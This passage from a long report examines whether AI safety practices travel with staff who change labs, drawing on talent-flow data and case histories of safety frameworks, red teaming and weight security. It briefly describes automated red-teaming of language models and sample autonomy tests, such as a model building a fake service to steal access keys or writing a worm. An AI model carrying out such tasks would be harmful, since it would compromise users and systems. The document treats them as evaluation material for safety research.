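Few safety researchers will found a company, but some will join an established one at a high level. The history of American colleges offers a parallel. During the 1970s and 1980s, many liberal arts colleges considered adding professional programmes, which prepare students for particular occupations. These were controversial because they departed from what such colleges were supposed to teach. *Executive migration and institutional change* (Kraatz and Moore, 2002) found that a college was more likely to adopt these programmes if its president had recently come from a college that already had them.

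Colleges were also more likely to adopt the programmes under presidents who had come from lower-status colleges. A president from a college with professional programmes could bring knowledge of how to run them, while one from a lower-status college might bring only a weaker attachment to the traditional curriculum, which would be closer to a norm than to a method.

It is harder to know how much the presidents themselves caused. A college's governing board usually chooses its president, and a board that wanted professional programmes had good reason to hire somebody who had run them. The new president may then have carried out a decision that the college had nearly made. The same doubt applies when an AI company appoints a well-known safety researcher to a senior post and announces a stricter policy six months later. The merger study is stronger on this point because its advisors did not choose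 their new colleagues, and nobody hired those colleagues to change them.

### Nuclear power after Three Mile Island

All these studies concern offices, where bad habits rarely cause deaths. Nuclear power is closer to the kind of safety at issue in AI, and its best-known reform brought in people with a strong safety culture. In March 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania had a serious accident. Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010) reports that the operators of American nuclear plants then created the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), on the recommendation of a panel set up by President Jimmy Carter. Former officers of the US nuclear navy led INPO at first.

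The navy's safety record made its officers an obvious choice. According to Drilling Contractor's *Learning from a zero-incident industry*, the navy's nuclear ships have had no radiological accident since the first, the submarine Nautilus, was launched in 1954. Officers who had spent years on such ships could bring both technical knowledge and an expectation that crews would follow procedures and report faults.

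The former officers at INPO could not bring the navy's chain of command with them. Admiral Hyman Rickover, who built the nuclear fleet, ran it by personal authority. In *Rickover and the Nuclear Navy*, Duncan writes that Rickover demeaned his subordinates and that anyone who failed to see that there was "only one ultimate authority" was likely to lose his job. INPO's board, by contrast, consisted entirely of executives from the companies INPO was supposed to judge, and a former officer who found fault with a plant could not simply order its managers to fix it.

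INPO therefore needed other ways to get plants to follow its standards. It gave each plant a numerical rating, and the industry's collective insurer considered the rating when setting the reactor's premium. World Nuclear News' *Nuclear the example for safety culture* reports that INPO also used peer pressure and sanctions. During its first 15 years, it persuaded some companies to shut down plants or delay starting them until they had resolved particular safety problems.

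The companies had a strong reason to put up with this. Rees's *Hostages of Each Other* describes how the accident set off a transformation in the industry's safety standards and management, which self-regulation carried through. The title refers to the operators' shared risk that an accident at one company's reactor could turn the public and the government against all of them. A careless operator was therefore a problem for all the others, and executives who might have ignored a retired officer's advice had to worry about what their peers thought.

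This history can't show how much the officers contributed, because every American operator faced the same accident, the same new institute and the same insurance arrangements at about the same time. No group of plants had the inspections without the navy's influence. A better test would follow plant managers from one site to another and compare each site's injuries or unplanned shutdowns before and after they arrived, much as the patent studies compared citations before and after a hire. The history does suggest that the officers could tell inspectors what a well-run control room looked like, while ratings, insurance costs and the opinion of other executives gave companies a reason to run one.

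The model would be hard to copy in some industries. The US commission that investigated the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill considered a similar institute for offshore drilling. World Nuclear News' *Nuclear power a leader in safety* listed several obstacles. The oil industry had many more projects and firms than the American nuclear industry, which had only 66 reactor sites and 26 companies. Its technology was also more varied, and its executives worried about protecting trade secrets. Both industries, however, depended completely on government permission to operate. William Reilly, the commission's co-chair, called INPO a complement to government regulation, not a substitute for it.

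Frontier AI resembles nuclear power in having few companies, and oil in its secrecy. Unlike companies in those industries, US AI developers need no comparable permission to operate. If former officers of a careful AI lab set up such an institute, they would have the expertise but much less to back it up.

### Conditions for conduct to transfer

Seniority matters most for decisions that only senior people can make, such as a college president proposing a new programme or a chief executive delaying a release. Everyday conduct seems to spread without as much authority, since financial advisors influenced one another even in an analysis that excluded supervisors.

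People who move as a group can partly make up for a lack of seniority. Five testers who move together can keep to their old standards even when one of them is tired or under pressure, and a newcomer to the team will see several people behaving the same way. The evidence for this is suggestive rather than strong, and most of it concerns misconduct. The same reasoning implies that a large lab that hires one person from a careful competitor should expect to change that person's habits more than its own.

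Founders hold senior positions and make up much of a new company's staff, and there are no established routines to replace. The law firms are the clearest example, but they also show that founders pass on bad practices as readily as good ones, sometimes without noticing.

Outside enforcement can keep a norm in place after the people who brought it have left or lost an argument. It also makes it harder to show that those people made a difference, because a company has reason to adopt the norm, whomever it hires, if an insurer or regulator would penalise it for not doing so.

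## Who moves between AI labs, and in which direction?

Data on moves between AI labs come mostly from online career profiles. They show that many people move between the leading labs and that Anthropic gains far more people than it loses.

### Arrivals and departures in 2026

The most recent figures come from Zeki Data, a British company that sells information about technical workers. *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026) reports Zeki's August 2026 analysis of 20,900 people at ten companies. The analysis covers research scientists, research engineers and similar technical staff, but not managers, executives, interns or people in customer-facing or non-technical jobs.

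Of the people who left Google DeepMind in the previous 12 months, 25% went to Anthropic, 21% to Meta and 14% to OpenAI. Google DeepMind was still growing, but more slowly. In the second quarter of 2023 it hired about 12 people for each one who left. By the third quarter of 2026, which was not over when Zeki compiled the data, the ratio had fallen to about two. In 2025 the ratio was 3 at Meta, 5.7 at OpenAI and 22 at Anthropic.

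A ratio of 22 means few people can take Anthropic's practices elsewhere. Google DeepMind has many more former staff who could carry its practices to other labs, and a quarter of its recent leavers joined Anthropic. Some knowledge may also flow back to the labs people leave, since semiconductor firms learned from the companies their former engineers had joined.

Google DeepMind probably gained specialists in large language models and systems that combine text with images or sound, although Zeki also reports that the lab had a net loss of expertise in these areas. These specialists made up 19.2% of the people who left and 15.6% of those who joined, but more people joined than left. At two arrivals per departure, about 31 specialists would have arrived for every 19 who left.

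Fast growth also means that a larger share of a lab's staff are new. Zeki puts the annual growth in research and engineering staff at 27% for Google DeepMind, 97% for OpenAI and 152% for Anthropic. A lab that grows by 152% in a year goes from 100 people to 252, so at least 60% of its staff at the end of the year are newcomers. The equivalent minimums are 49% for OpenAI and 21% for Google DeepMind.

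A lab full of newcomers should be easier for a recruit to influence, as young labs are, but it also has fewer experienced people to teach its existing norms. Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* cites an unnamed source who said Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, was similarly concerned about people joining for the money rather than the mission.

### SignalFire's earlier figures

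SignalFire (2025), a venture capital firm that backs AI companies, reported a similar pattern a year earlier, in May 2025. It said engineers were eight times more likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic than to go the other way, and it put the ratio for Google DeepMind at nearly 11 to 1 in Anthropic's favour.

Google DeepMind kept most of its recruits despite these ratios. SignalFire found that 78% were still there after two years, almost the same as Anthropic's 80% and well above OpenAI's 67%. The retention figures covered 2023 and 2024 and came from LinkedIn profiles, which people write themselves and may not keep up to date. Semafor's *Meta has best hiring, retention rates among Big Tech, study shows* (2025) added that small headcounts and short histories make retention at Anthropic and OpenAI hard to assess.

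SignalFire did not update the lab-to-lab ratios in its next annual report (SignalFire, 2026), so they date from before the summer of 2025, when Meta recruited heavily for its new Superintelligence Labs. Press reports suggest that the main direction of movement has changed since then. Keenable's *Meta pulled 22 researchers in 2025*, a compilation of such reports, lists 23 moves to Meta between January 2025 and September 2026. Of the 22 that happened in 2025, 15 were directly from OpenAI. For 2026, it lists six departures from Google DeepMind, four of them to Anthropic.

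Lists like this can help spot a wave of hiring but not measure it. This one contains 42 moves between leading labs. A second compilation from the same site, Keenable's *Meta was the central clearinghouse in the frontier-lab talent market*, found 68 in a slightly shorter period. Both miss anyone whose move did not make the news.

Even the systematic sources disagree. SignalFire's *Code, culture, and competitive edge* (2025) reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta were adding engineers two to three times as fast as they were losing them. Zeki's ratios for the same year were 22 for Anthropic, 5.7 for OpenAI and 3 for Meta. SignalFire also counted ordinary software and infrastructure engineers, and the two sources may have covered different months, but these differences seem unlikely to explain a sevenfold gap for Anthropic.

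Zeki's figure is the more plausible of the two. If Anthropic grew by 152% in a year while hiring only three people for each one who left, it would have lost 76 people for every 100 it had at the start. That is hard to reconcile with SignalFire's own finding that 80% of recruits stayed for two years. Still, because the two figures disagree, their direction is more reliable than their exact size.

### How size and hiring affect a ratio

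A growing company can have a high ratio of arrivals to departures even if its staff are just as likely to leave as staff elsewhere. If a tenth of the people at each lab leave every year, a lab that grows by 27% must hire 37 people for every 100 it started with, 10 to replace those who left and 27 to grow. Its ratio is 37 to 10, or 3.7. The table repeats this calculation with Zeki's growth rates.

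| Lab | Annual growth in technical staff | Arrivals per departure if 10% left | Arrivals per departure in Zeki's data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | 27% | 3.7 | About 2 |
| OpenAI | 97% | 10.7 | 5.7 |
| Anthropic | 152% | 16.2 | 22 |

If staff at both labs were equally likely to leave, Anthropic's ratio would still be more than four times Google DeepMind's because Anthropic is growing faster. In Zeki's data it is about 11 times as high, so Anthropic probably does keep people better, but growth explains a good part of the gap. The comparison is rough because the growth rates appear to be averages over several years, while Google DeepMind's ratio comes from a single recent quarter.

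The ratio of moves between two labs also depends on how many people each employs. In a hypothetical example, a large lab has 4,000 staff and a small one has 1,000. A tenth of the staff at each lab leave in a year, and those who leave choose at random among 10,000 vacancies across the industry. The large lab has 800 of these vacancies, and the small lab, which is growing quickly, has 1,600.

Of the 400 people who leave the large lab, 64 (16%) join the small one. Of the 100 who leave the small lab, 8 (8%) join the large one. Nobody prefers either lab, but moves to the small lab outnumber moves to the large one 8 to 1 because the large lab has four times as many people who might leave and the small lab has twice as many vacancies.

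The example also shows why it matters whether a ratio compares numbers of people or each person's chance of moving. Eight times as many people move from the large lab to the small one as in the other direction, but an employee of the large lab is only twice as likely to switch as an employee of the small lab. SignalFire described its OpenAI figure as a likelihood and its Google DeepMind figure as a ratio, without explaining whether it had adjusted for the size of the labs. Nolan (2025), in *OpenAI and DeepMind are losing engineers to Anthropic*, then wrote that OpenAI's engineers were "eight times more likely to leave the company for Anthropic", which leaves out the comparison with people moving the other way.

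SignalFire acknowledged that some of the imbalance was to be expected, because Anthropic was a fashionable start-up and Google DeepMind had a larger, longer-serving team. The ratio can also change with the size of the labs, even if people's preferences stay the same. If the small lab in the example grew to 4,000 people and nothing else changed, the ratio would fall from 8:1 to 2:1.

The number of people who arrive matters more for the spread of practices than their reasons for moving. In the example, the 64 people who join the small lab equal about 6% of its original staff, while the 8 who join the large lab equal 0.2% of its original staff.

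### AI job moves from 2010 to 2022

*Understanding Interfirm AI Talent Flow Networks through Online Professional Profiles* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) is a larger study that covers a longer period. It draws on a database of about 535 million employment records from 58 countries. The researchers classed a job as AI work if its title or description contained any of 213 terms. When someone's next job was at a different parent company, they recorded a link from the old employer to the new one, and counted it as an AI move if the job the person left was an AI job. They built separate networks for listed companies headquartered in the United States, Europe and Southeast Asia, and excluded moves between those regions.

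AI workers who changed jobs increasingly went to the same companies. The top tenth of companies that hired AI workers received 55.8% of those who moved in 2010 and 73.0% in 2022. Other workers were even more concentrated in where they moved, with the top tenth of companies receiving about 83% of them throughout the period.

Some of the rise in concentration may reflect an increase in the number of AI moves, because the calculation covers only companies that received at least one person. If 100 companies receive 200 people between them, the bottom 90 must receive at least 90, so the top ten can receive no more than 55% of the total. If the same companies receive 1,000 people, the limit rises to 91%.

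Companies that had already hired many AI workers also tended to attract more. In the United States, a company with twice as many past AI hires as another could expect about 2.06 times as many new ones, compared with 1.95 times for other workers. The advantage is small, and Li and colleagues note that it may partly reflect lasting differences in how attractive companies are as employers.

The leading companies changed often, however. Li and colleagues ranked companies with PageRank, a measure that gives a company a high score if it receives people from other high-scoring companies. They called the top tenth the core of the network, and measured how much of it remained from one year to the next:

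| Region | Core companies that kept their place, AI moves | Core companies that kept their place, other moves |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 72.6% | 90.5% |
| Europe | 66.9% | 91.0% |
| Southeast Asia | 32.0% | 79.8% |

In a typical year, more than a quarter of the core companies in the American AI network dropped out of the core. Some of this turnover may be due to chance, because a few moves can change a company's rank when there are few moves overall. If most of it is real, AI workers from many employers have been gathering at a changing set of companies, which would give a practice more ways to spread than a fixed set of leaders would.

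Most of these companies are not AI labs, though. The ten most central in the American network in 2022 included JPMorgan Chase, Walmart and General Motors. The study covers only listed companies, so it leaves out OpenAI and Anthropic and treats Google DeepMind as part of its parent, Alphabet. It therefore misses the best-known move of the period, when a group of OpenAI staff left to found Anthropic. It also misses the hiring boom that followed ChatGPT, because Li and colleagues stopped at 2022, after which the records of moves became less complete.

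### What career profiles leave out

Career profiles list employers and dates, but they rarely show whether a researcher tested models for dangerous capabilities or made them faster, because many labs give both kinds of researcher the title "member of technical staff". Zeki's data probably include many safety researchers, but the published figures do not separate them from everyone else.

Zeki excludes managers and executives, which is sensible for measuring technical talent. But they are some of the most important people for safety norms, because they can delay a release. Figures for all employees are too broad, since they increasingly cover people who sell AI products. *What do frontier AI companies' job postings reveal about their plans?* (Denain and Hutcheson, 2026) found that research made up only 12% of open roles at Anthropic and 7% at OpenAI in March 2026, while sales and related jobs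 made up 31% and 28%.

Meta is particularly hard to study because its AI staff have no separate company page on LinkedIn. SignalFire therefore left Meta's AI division out of its comparisons of AI labs in both 2025 and 2026. Zeki publishes figures for Meta but describes its dataset as proprietary (Zeki Data, 2025), so outsiders can't easily check how it decides whom to count.

Totals also don't show whether people moved alone or together. Three researchers who worked on AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, joined Anthropic in close succession in 2026. Mira Murati, OpenAI's former technology chief, had reportedly hired 20 people from OpenAI for her 60-person start-up, Thinking Machines Lab, before she announced it. These 20 would count the same in a ratio as 20 people who left for 20 different companies, but a group that makes up a third of a new company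 has a far better chance of keeping its old habits.

Some researchers also return to labs they left. Axios reports that Lilian Weng, a co-founder of Thinking Machines, was returning to OpenAI, and that several of Meta's prized recruits soon left, some for OpenAI. Moves in opposite directions cancel out in a net flow, but each return is a chance to bring back something learned elsewhere. Career data also leave out the kind of conversations between former colleagues that mattered so much to the laser builders.

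The most serious gap is that these sources don't record what changed at a lab after someone arrived. Li and colleagues come closest, because they followed companies after their position in the network changed. A company that rose by one standard deviation was worth about 2.3% more the following year, after they adjusted for its assets and staff numbers. They acknowledge that good business prospects might attract both workers and investors. A company's value is also weak evidence of whether it tests its models more carefully. To study that, researchers would need to match the dates of moves with the dates when labs adopted particular practices.

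### Counting safety staff

The available counts of safety staff are rough and vary widely. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) estimates that 40 people at Anthropic, 30 at Google DeepMind and 15 at OpenAI worked full-time on technical safety research. Its author looked at team pages, LinkedIn profiles and published research, then made "an intuitive guess". One commenter put Google DeepMind's safety team at more than 40. Another noticed that the author had raised the figures for past years since an earlier version of the post, and suggested that the current total might be 50% to 100% too low.

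In a March 2026 Bloomberg column, *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't*, Olson (2026) gave a much higher estimate. According to Mentat's summary of the column, *Safety's rounding error*, Olson counted about 373 full-time safety workers, or 3.4% of the more than 11,000 employees at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI. About 200 of them were at OpenAI, and two or three at xAI.

OpenAI's safety staff are unlikely to have grown from 15 to 200 within months, so the two estimates must cover different jobs. The lower estimate covers only technical safety research, and its author accepted that it could miss many people who work on safety part of the time. Mentat points out that the higher estimate leaves the category undefined. It may include, for example, people who enforce rules against misuse, whose skills differ from those of people who design capability tests.

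Job postings and publications are less direct indicators. The careers organisation 80,000 Hours, in *Understanding trends in our AI job postings*, reported fewer safety-relevant openings at OpenAI over the previous year and more at Google DeepMind. But Denain and Hutcheson warn that one posting may lead to ten hires or none. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* compares the share of each lab's publications that concern safety. It cautions that the labs publish differently, and it drew on an index of papers for Google DeepMind but on company websites for OpenAI and Anthropic.

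None of these sources counts safety staff who moved from one lab to another. The number is probably small. If a tenth of Olson's 373 people left their jobs each year, about 37 would leave across four labs, and only some would join a competitor. That is too few for the statistical methods that worked on thousands of patents, but a researcher could follow each person and check what their new lab did next.

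## Which AI safety practices can be traced to people who changed labs?

The history of individual practices can provide some of the evidence that career profiles lack, because labs date their policies and sometimes thank the people who helped write them.

The evidence that a person brought a practice to a lab is strong if they arrived before the lab had the practice, had the authority to introduce it, and brought something the lab could not have read in a published document. The evidence is suggestive if the first two conditions hold but the lab could have learned the practice elsewhere. The case is undecidable if the known facts fit about equally well whether or not the person brought the practice.

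### Anthropic's founders and ARC Evals

In 2020 Dario Amodei, then OpenAI's vice president of research, left the company with his sister Daniela and several other researchers. Fortune (2025) reports that they left partly because they thought OpenAI was putting commercial success ahead of safety. They founded Anthropic in 2021. They had the same advantages as the founders of the law firms, and they also arrived as a group.

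Anthropic published the first frontier safety framework in September 2023. Its founders had already left OpenAI by then and had the authority to adopt the framework. But OpenAI had no such framework when they left, so at most they brought the concern that made them want one.

Anthropic gives much of the credit for the policy to people it did not employ. Anthropic (2023) wrote in the policy that its commitments were in the spirit of a framework that Paul Christiano and ARC Evals were developing, and in the announcement it credited ARC Evals with "originating and spearheading" that framework. ARC Evals, which tested AI models for dangerous abilities, took the name METR in December 2023 when it left the non-profit that had incubated it, the Alignment Research Center.

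Earlier job moves are part of this history. Christiano led research at OpenAI on aligning language models, or making them behave as people intend, before he founded the Alignment Research Center (ARC) in 2021. Beth Barnes, who led ARC Evals, had also worked at OpenAI. Two groups of former OpenAI staff therefore left at about the same time and later worked together on something OpenAI did not have, so they came closer to inventing a practice than to spreading one.

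Anthropic also learned practical know-how from ARC Evals, in a similar way to the laser builders. Its first policy included five sample tasks for testing whether a model could operate without human help, developed in consultation with Christiano and ARC Evals, which had already helped Anthropic test an earlier model. One task required the model to set up a fake copy of Anthropic's service to steal customers' access keys, and another required it to write a worm that would spread to poorly protected computers. Each task was meant to take a human expert two to eight hours. A model passed a task if it succeeded at least once in ten attempts, and passing half the tasks would trigger the warning.

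Christiano did not join Anthropic's staff, but he was one of the first trustees of its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which the board had to consult before changing the policy. METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) thanks Holden Karnofsky for help with framing the idea. He did not join Anthropic until 2025, when the policy was more than a year old.

Former OpenAI staff were central to Anthropic's framework, but they worked out the idea after leaving OpenAI, so the evidence that job moves led to it is only suggestive. There is strong evidence that personal contact shaped the framework, because Anthropic acknowledged in writing the help it received.

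### How other labs came to have frameworks

OpenAI published its first framework in December 2023, and Google DeepMind followed in May 2024. Neither needed to hire anyone from Anthropic to learn what a framework contained. A week after Anthropic's policy appeared, ARC Evals published a description of the five parts of a good one, with sample language:

- Limits are the test results that would show it is unsafe to continue.
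- Protections are the measures needed to contain the risk.
- Evaluation covers the procedures for catching early warning signs.
- Response is what the developer will do if a model passes the limits before the protections are ready.
- Accountability covers how others can check that the developer keeps its word.

Anthropic openly encouraged competitors to copy its policy rather than concealing it. In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, the company wrote that it would like every frontier developer to adopt such a policy, and noted that the British government was also promoting the idea.

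OpenAI gave the work to a new Preparedness team, which was responsible for research, evaluations and reports to an internal safety group. The team's first head, Aleksander Madry, came from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology rather than Anthropic, though other staff may have brought ideas from Anthropic.

The frameworks' contents are a better guide to their origins than their dates. The first three frameworks all tied testing to "effective compute", a measure of training resources that also counts improvements in technique. Anthropic promised to test its models after every fourfold increase, and every three months to catch improvements made after the main training. OpenAI chose a twofold increase. Google DeepMind aimed to test after every sixfold increase and every three months of further training. The shared unit suggests a common source, while the different numbers suggest that each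 company decided for itself how much testing it could manage.

The thresholds also overlap. The table compares how five companies described one level of concern about chemical and biological weapons, using wording METR collected in December 2025. Some of these companies have since revised their frameworks.

| Company | Name of the level | Whom the model would help | What it would help them do |
|---|---|---|---|
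| Anthropic | CBRN-3 | People with a basic technical background, such as a science degree | Make or obtain, and use, a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon |
| OpenAI | High | Novices with a basic technical background | Create a known biological or chemical threat |
| Google DeepMind | Uplift level 1 | People or groups with low to medium resources | Cause additional harm on a severe scale |
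| Microsoft | High | People with medium skill, such as a science education | Develop and deliver a known threat |
| Meta | Outcome 1 | People with low or moderate skill | Obtain known weapons of medium impact |

Anthropic and OpenAI describe nearly the same person in their thresholds. Google DeepMind's threshold depends on resources and expected harm instead, so the company probably borrowed the general structure more than the wording.

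The companies also had to choose a baseline to compare a model with. OpenAI uses the tools available in 2021, and Google DeepMind uses a world without generative AI. Anthropic's first policy used search engines and textbooks. None of the three includes competitors' chatbots in the baseline. Anthropic's reason was that including them could start a "race to the bottom" in which companies justified each dangerous model by pointing to the one before it.

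Labs that shared a method had quite different norms for what to do once a competitor had released something dangerous. When OpenAI revised its framework in April 2025, Fortune (2025) reported that the company would consider releasing even a "critical risk" model if a rival had already released a similar one. Anthropic's first policy allowed a substantial loosening only in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state developing AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent. ARC Evals had suggested an exception between these two. Under its proposal, a developer might continue if its rivals' progress was dangerous enough and it had tried everything else, but it should tell its staff, board and government that its own work was no longer safe.

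Two smaller resemblances show how easily wording can spread without anyone changing labs. Magic opened its list of risks with "Our current understanding suggests at least four threat models", while Anthropic's earlier policy had opened its list with "Our current understanding suggests at least two general sources". Magic also planned to test for "autonomous replication and adaptation", ARC Evals' term for a model's ability to gain resources, copy itself and cope with new problems. Microsoft grades risks as low, medium, high or critical, the same four levels as in OpenAI's first framework. Microsoft's role as OpenAI's main investor and technology partner explains this match more simply than a job move would.

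We cannot tell whether any recruit helped spread the frameworks beyond Anthropic. Staff moved between these companies throughout the period, and some may have argued for a framework or helped write one. But nothing in the texts required inside knowledge, and the companies had other reasons to act, including a public promise 16 of them made at a summit in Seoul in May 2024.

A recruit would probably matter more after a lab has published its framework, because somebody then has to run the tests. ARC Evals predicted in 2023 that the people who had put these policies into practice would become "immensely valuable resources" for regulators, and described them as people to hire.

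### Red teaming

Red teaming is much older than the leading AI labs. During the Cold War, American military planners had a red team play the Soviet side in exercises. By the 1970s, groups called tiger teams were trying to break into computer systems at their owners' request. Any security engineer who joined an AI lab would have known the basic idea.

The best-known candidate for a transfer between labs is an automated method for testing language models. In February 2022, DeepMind published a paper in which one language model wrote questions designed to elicit offensive answers from another, and a third program picked out the offensive replies. The method found tens of thousands of them, far more than a small team could have collected by hand. The paper's first author was Ethan Perez, who was finishing a doctorate at New York University.

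Perez moved to Anthropic that year. In August 2022 he co-authored an Anthropic paper on red teaming by people, and in December he was first author of another in which language models wrote tests of other models' behaviour. The December paper extended the idea he had worked on at DeepMind. It had dozens of co-authors at Anthropic, so some of his new colleagues probably learned the method by working on it with him.

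Anthropic was already red teaming before Perez arrived. For a paper published in April 2022, which Perez did not co-write, it had paid people to provoke harmful answers from its models. His arrival may explain why Anthropic automated the work when it did. But DeepMind had published the method in February, so anyone at Anthropic could have read about it and built their own version.

The DeepMind paper on automated red teaming came out within months of Perez's move to Anthropic, so the dates can't separate their effects. The patent studies could compare thousands of recruits, but this case involves only one. Perez needed little authority to use the method, because a researcher can write test questions without persuading the people who decide on releases. The evidence here can't settle whether the method reached Anthropic through him or through the paper, although it seems likely that he saved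 Anthropic some of the failed attempts that the paper omitted for lack of space.

OpenAI relied more visibly on outsiders. More than 50 external experts in fields such as cybersecurity and biological risk tested GPT-4 for the company before its release in March 2023. ARC Evals also tested both GPT-4 and Anthropic's models for the ability to act without human help. A tester who works with two labs in the same year can, as far as confidentiality allows, carry know-how between them without changing jobs, and this could easily spread more red-teaming skill than a single hire.

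Anthropic's 2023 policy made red-teaming a pass-or-fail test. Anthropic could release a model at the policy's next danger level only if world-class experts had attacked it, probably for many dozens of hours on each topic, without getting substantial help towards a catastrophe. The policy contrasts this with "merely a commitment to perform red-teaming". It also committed Anthropic to a process for sharing red-teaming results with other labs, subject to legal and security limits. There is no sign that the pass-or-fail rule came from a recruit's earlier employer. The closest known source is again the work with ARC Evals, which had proposed fixing limits in advance.

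### Protecting model weights

Security is the practice that can be traced most clearly to an earlier employer, but the earlier employers were ordinary technology companies. Jason Clinton joined Anthropic in April 2023 as its first chief information security officer. According to Databricks' speaker biography, *Jason Clinton*, he had spent more than a decade at Google, most recently leading infrastructure security for the Chrome browser. He had plenty of authority at Anthropic. VentureBeat described him later that year as one of only three senior leaders reporting to Amodei. He estimated in an interview with VentureBeat that he spent almost half his time on protecting the model weights.

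In July 2023, three months after he arrived, Anthropic's *Frontier Model Security* (2023) recommended "two-party control" for every system used to develop or run advanced models. Nobody would have permanent access to the most sensitive systems. Employees would ask a colleague for temporary access and give a business reason. Anthropic wrote that it was already implementing this.

Google protects its own systems in almost the same way. Google says an engineer must apply for temporary access, explain why the company needs it and get approval from another authorised person. The access usually lasts less than a day. Both companies use the term "multi-party authorization". In its post, Anthropic also recommended SLSA, a public standard for tracing where software came from and who approved it. Its key ideas came from a system that Google built for itself.

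Clinton therefore arrived before Anthropic announced the practice, had the authority to introduce it and came from a company that used it. The case is weaker on the third question, because Google (2019) had described its software controls, and their use against insiders, more than three years before he moved. *Design for Least Privilege* (Barrett, Joyner and colleagues, 2020), a chapter in a book by Google staff, recommends against permanent access to highly sensitive data and discusses approval by more than one person. Anthropic itself wrote that major technology companies already used this approach widely. It also took outside advice, and its September 2023 policy drew on a then-forthcoming RAND report on protecting model weights.

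Someone who had worked under these controls could still bring knowledge that isn't in the published description. Google makes an exception so that its engineers can get back in if the system locks everyone out. It also warns that one of its strictest controls can slow down new projects and experiments, which is a serious drawback for an AI lab, where experiments are much of the work. An engineer from Google would have seen colleagues deal with these problems, and might know which exceptions were reasonable rather than just convenient.

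Two-person approval also depends on the second person being willing to refuse. Barrett and colleagues warn that reviews of who used emergency access can become "rubber stamps" unless the culture supports them. A lab could install the same software as Google and still have staff who approve every request within ten seconds. If Clinton helped Anthropic avoid this, he contributed something a manual could not, but no public evidence shows whether he did.

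Anthropic took a long time to put two-party authorisation fully in place. Its 2023 policy listed approval by more than one person among the measures for models at the next danger level, which it first applied in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4. In the announcement, which covers more than 100 security controls, Anthropic describes two-party authorisation for access to model weights as one of several practices that followed the example of "other security-conscious organizations". It describes as less common its limit on how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights. Because the weights are very large files, the limit gives Anthropic more time to notice a theft. This control is the better suited of the two to AI, and there is no obvious sign that staff brought it from a previous employer.

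OpenAI is a useful comparison because its new security chief may have improved its security measures but can't have introduced them. OpenAI hired Dane Stuckey in October 2024 from the data company Palantir, where he had held the same job. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Brings On Security Executive Dane Stuckey From Palantir* (2024) reports that he would share the role with Matt Knight, whom OpenAI had promoted from within the month before. OpenAI had already described its security measures in June 2024. Maginative's *OpenAI Shares Insights on How It's Securing AI Research Infrastructure* lists time-limited access for researchers, restrictions on outgoing data and approval by more than one person before anyone could reach unreleased weights.

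The evidence that Clinton carried Google's access controls to Anthropic is suggestive, and stronger than the evidence for the other three practices. The resemblance is specific and the timing fits. But OpenAI has similar controls, so Anthropic would probably have adopted something like them without him, though perhaps later. Hill reports in *Anthropic Expands Security Team With CISO Hire From Netflix* that Clinton became deputy to another former Google manager, Vitaly Gudanets, who had spent more than a decade at Google and then nearly four years at Netflix. Clinton told VentureBeat that there were no experts in AI security to hire, so labs that want experienced security staff have to look outside AI.

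### Safety leaders hired by rivals

Jan Leike moved from OpenAI to Anthropic in May 2024. At OpenAI he had co-led the Superalignment team, which worked on how to control AI systems much more capable than people. He announced that his new team would study scalable oversight (ways for people to supervise work they can't fully check themselves), weak-to-strong generalisation (using a weaker model to help train a stronger one), and the use of AI to do alignment research.

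These subjects closely matched his old team's work, so Leike took a research programme with him. He was also senior enough to hire and direct people. But OpenAI had announced the programme in July 2023 and published its first results on weak-to-strong generalisation that December, and Anthropic had published research on scalable oversight in 2022.

Leike and Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had also exchanged ideas long before they were colleagues. In 2017, when Leike was at DeepMind and Amodei and Christiano were at OpenAI, the three co-wrote an influential paper on training AI systems from people's preferences. The field's senior researchers knew each other well enough that they could also learn from each other without changing jobs.

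Some evidence suggests that Leike changed Anthropic's research, but there is less reason to think he changed what the company does before releasing a model. Anthropic had adopted its framework eight months before he arrived and had started red teaming even earlier. If he strengthened either, the published record doesn't separate his contribution from that of people already there.

The second case went in the other direction, from Anthropic to OpenAI. In December 2025, OpenAI advertised for a new head of preparedness, with a base salary of up to $555,000. Tang, in *OpenAI fills safety job listed at US$555,000 with Anthropic hire*, reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced the appointment of Dylan Scandinaro on 3 February 2026. Scandinaro had previously appeared as a member of a safety team at Anthropic. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI hires Anthropic's Dylan Scandinaro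 to lead AI safety*, Altman called him "by far the best candidate".

Scandinaro moved from Anthropic to OpenAI, while most people who moved between the two companies went the other way. His appointment put someone with experience of Anthropic's safety work in charge of the team that tests OpenAI's models for severe risks.

Scandinaro didn't introduce OpenAI's framework, which was more than two years old when he arrived. In May 2026, the company published a second document, the Frontier Governance Framework. OpenAI (2026) said the document was meant to show how its practices fitted new legal requirements in California and the European Union. The older framework remained the foundation. A new law is enough to explain such a document, whoever runs the safety team.

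Later in 2026, OpenAI took further precautions after its tests indicated that a forthcoming model, Astra, might reach the "critical" level for cybersecurity, the highest in its framework. A security incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, had also occurred recently. SecurityWeek reports that OpenAI paused one type of training for two weeks on models it intended to release, and put its largest planned training run on hold. OpenAI also moved programs written by its models into more isolated systems and introduced continuous monitoring.

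This is what Ruth had hoped to see at her new lab, a delay after a worrying test result. But the rule behind the delay predates Scandinaro, since the April 2025 version of OpenAI's framework already required safeguards during development for any model that reached the critical level. OpenAI might have followed this rule under any head of preparedness, or a less experienced one might have accepted a more reassuring interpretation of the tests. Both are plausible, so the effect of his appointment is unknown. Records of who argued for the pause and what the leadership first proposed would help settle the question.

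### Labs that hired from rivals without adopting their practices

Elon Musk's company xAI appears to be the clearest case of a lab that hired widely from careful competitors without coming to resemble them. The founding team it introduced in July 2023 included people who had worked at OpenAI, DeepMind, Google and Microsoft. This suggests that people do not reliably bring safety practices with them when they change labs.

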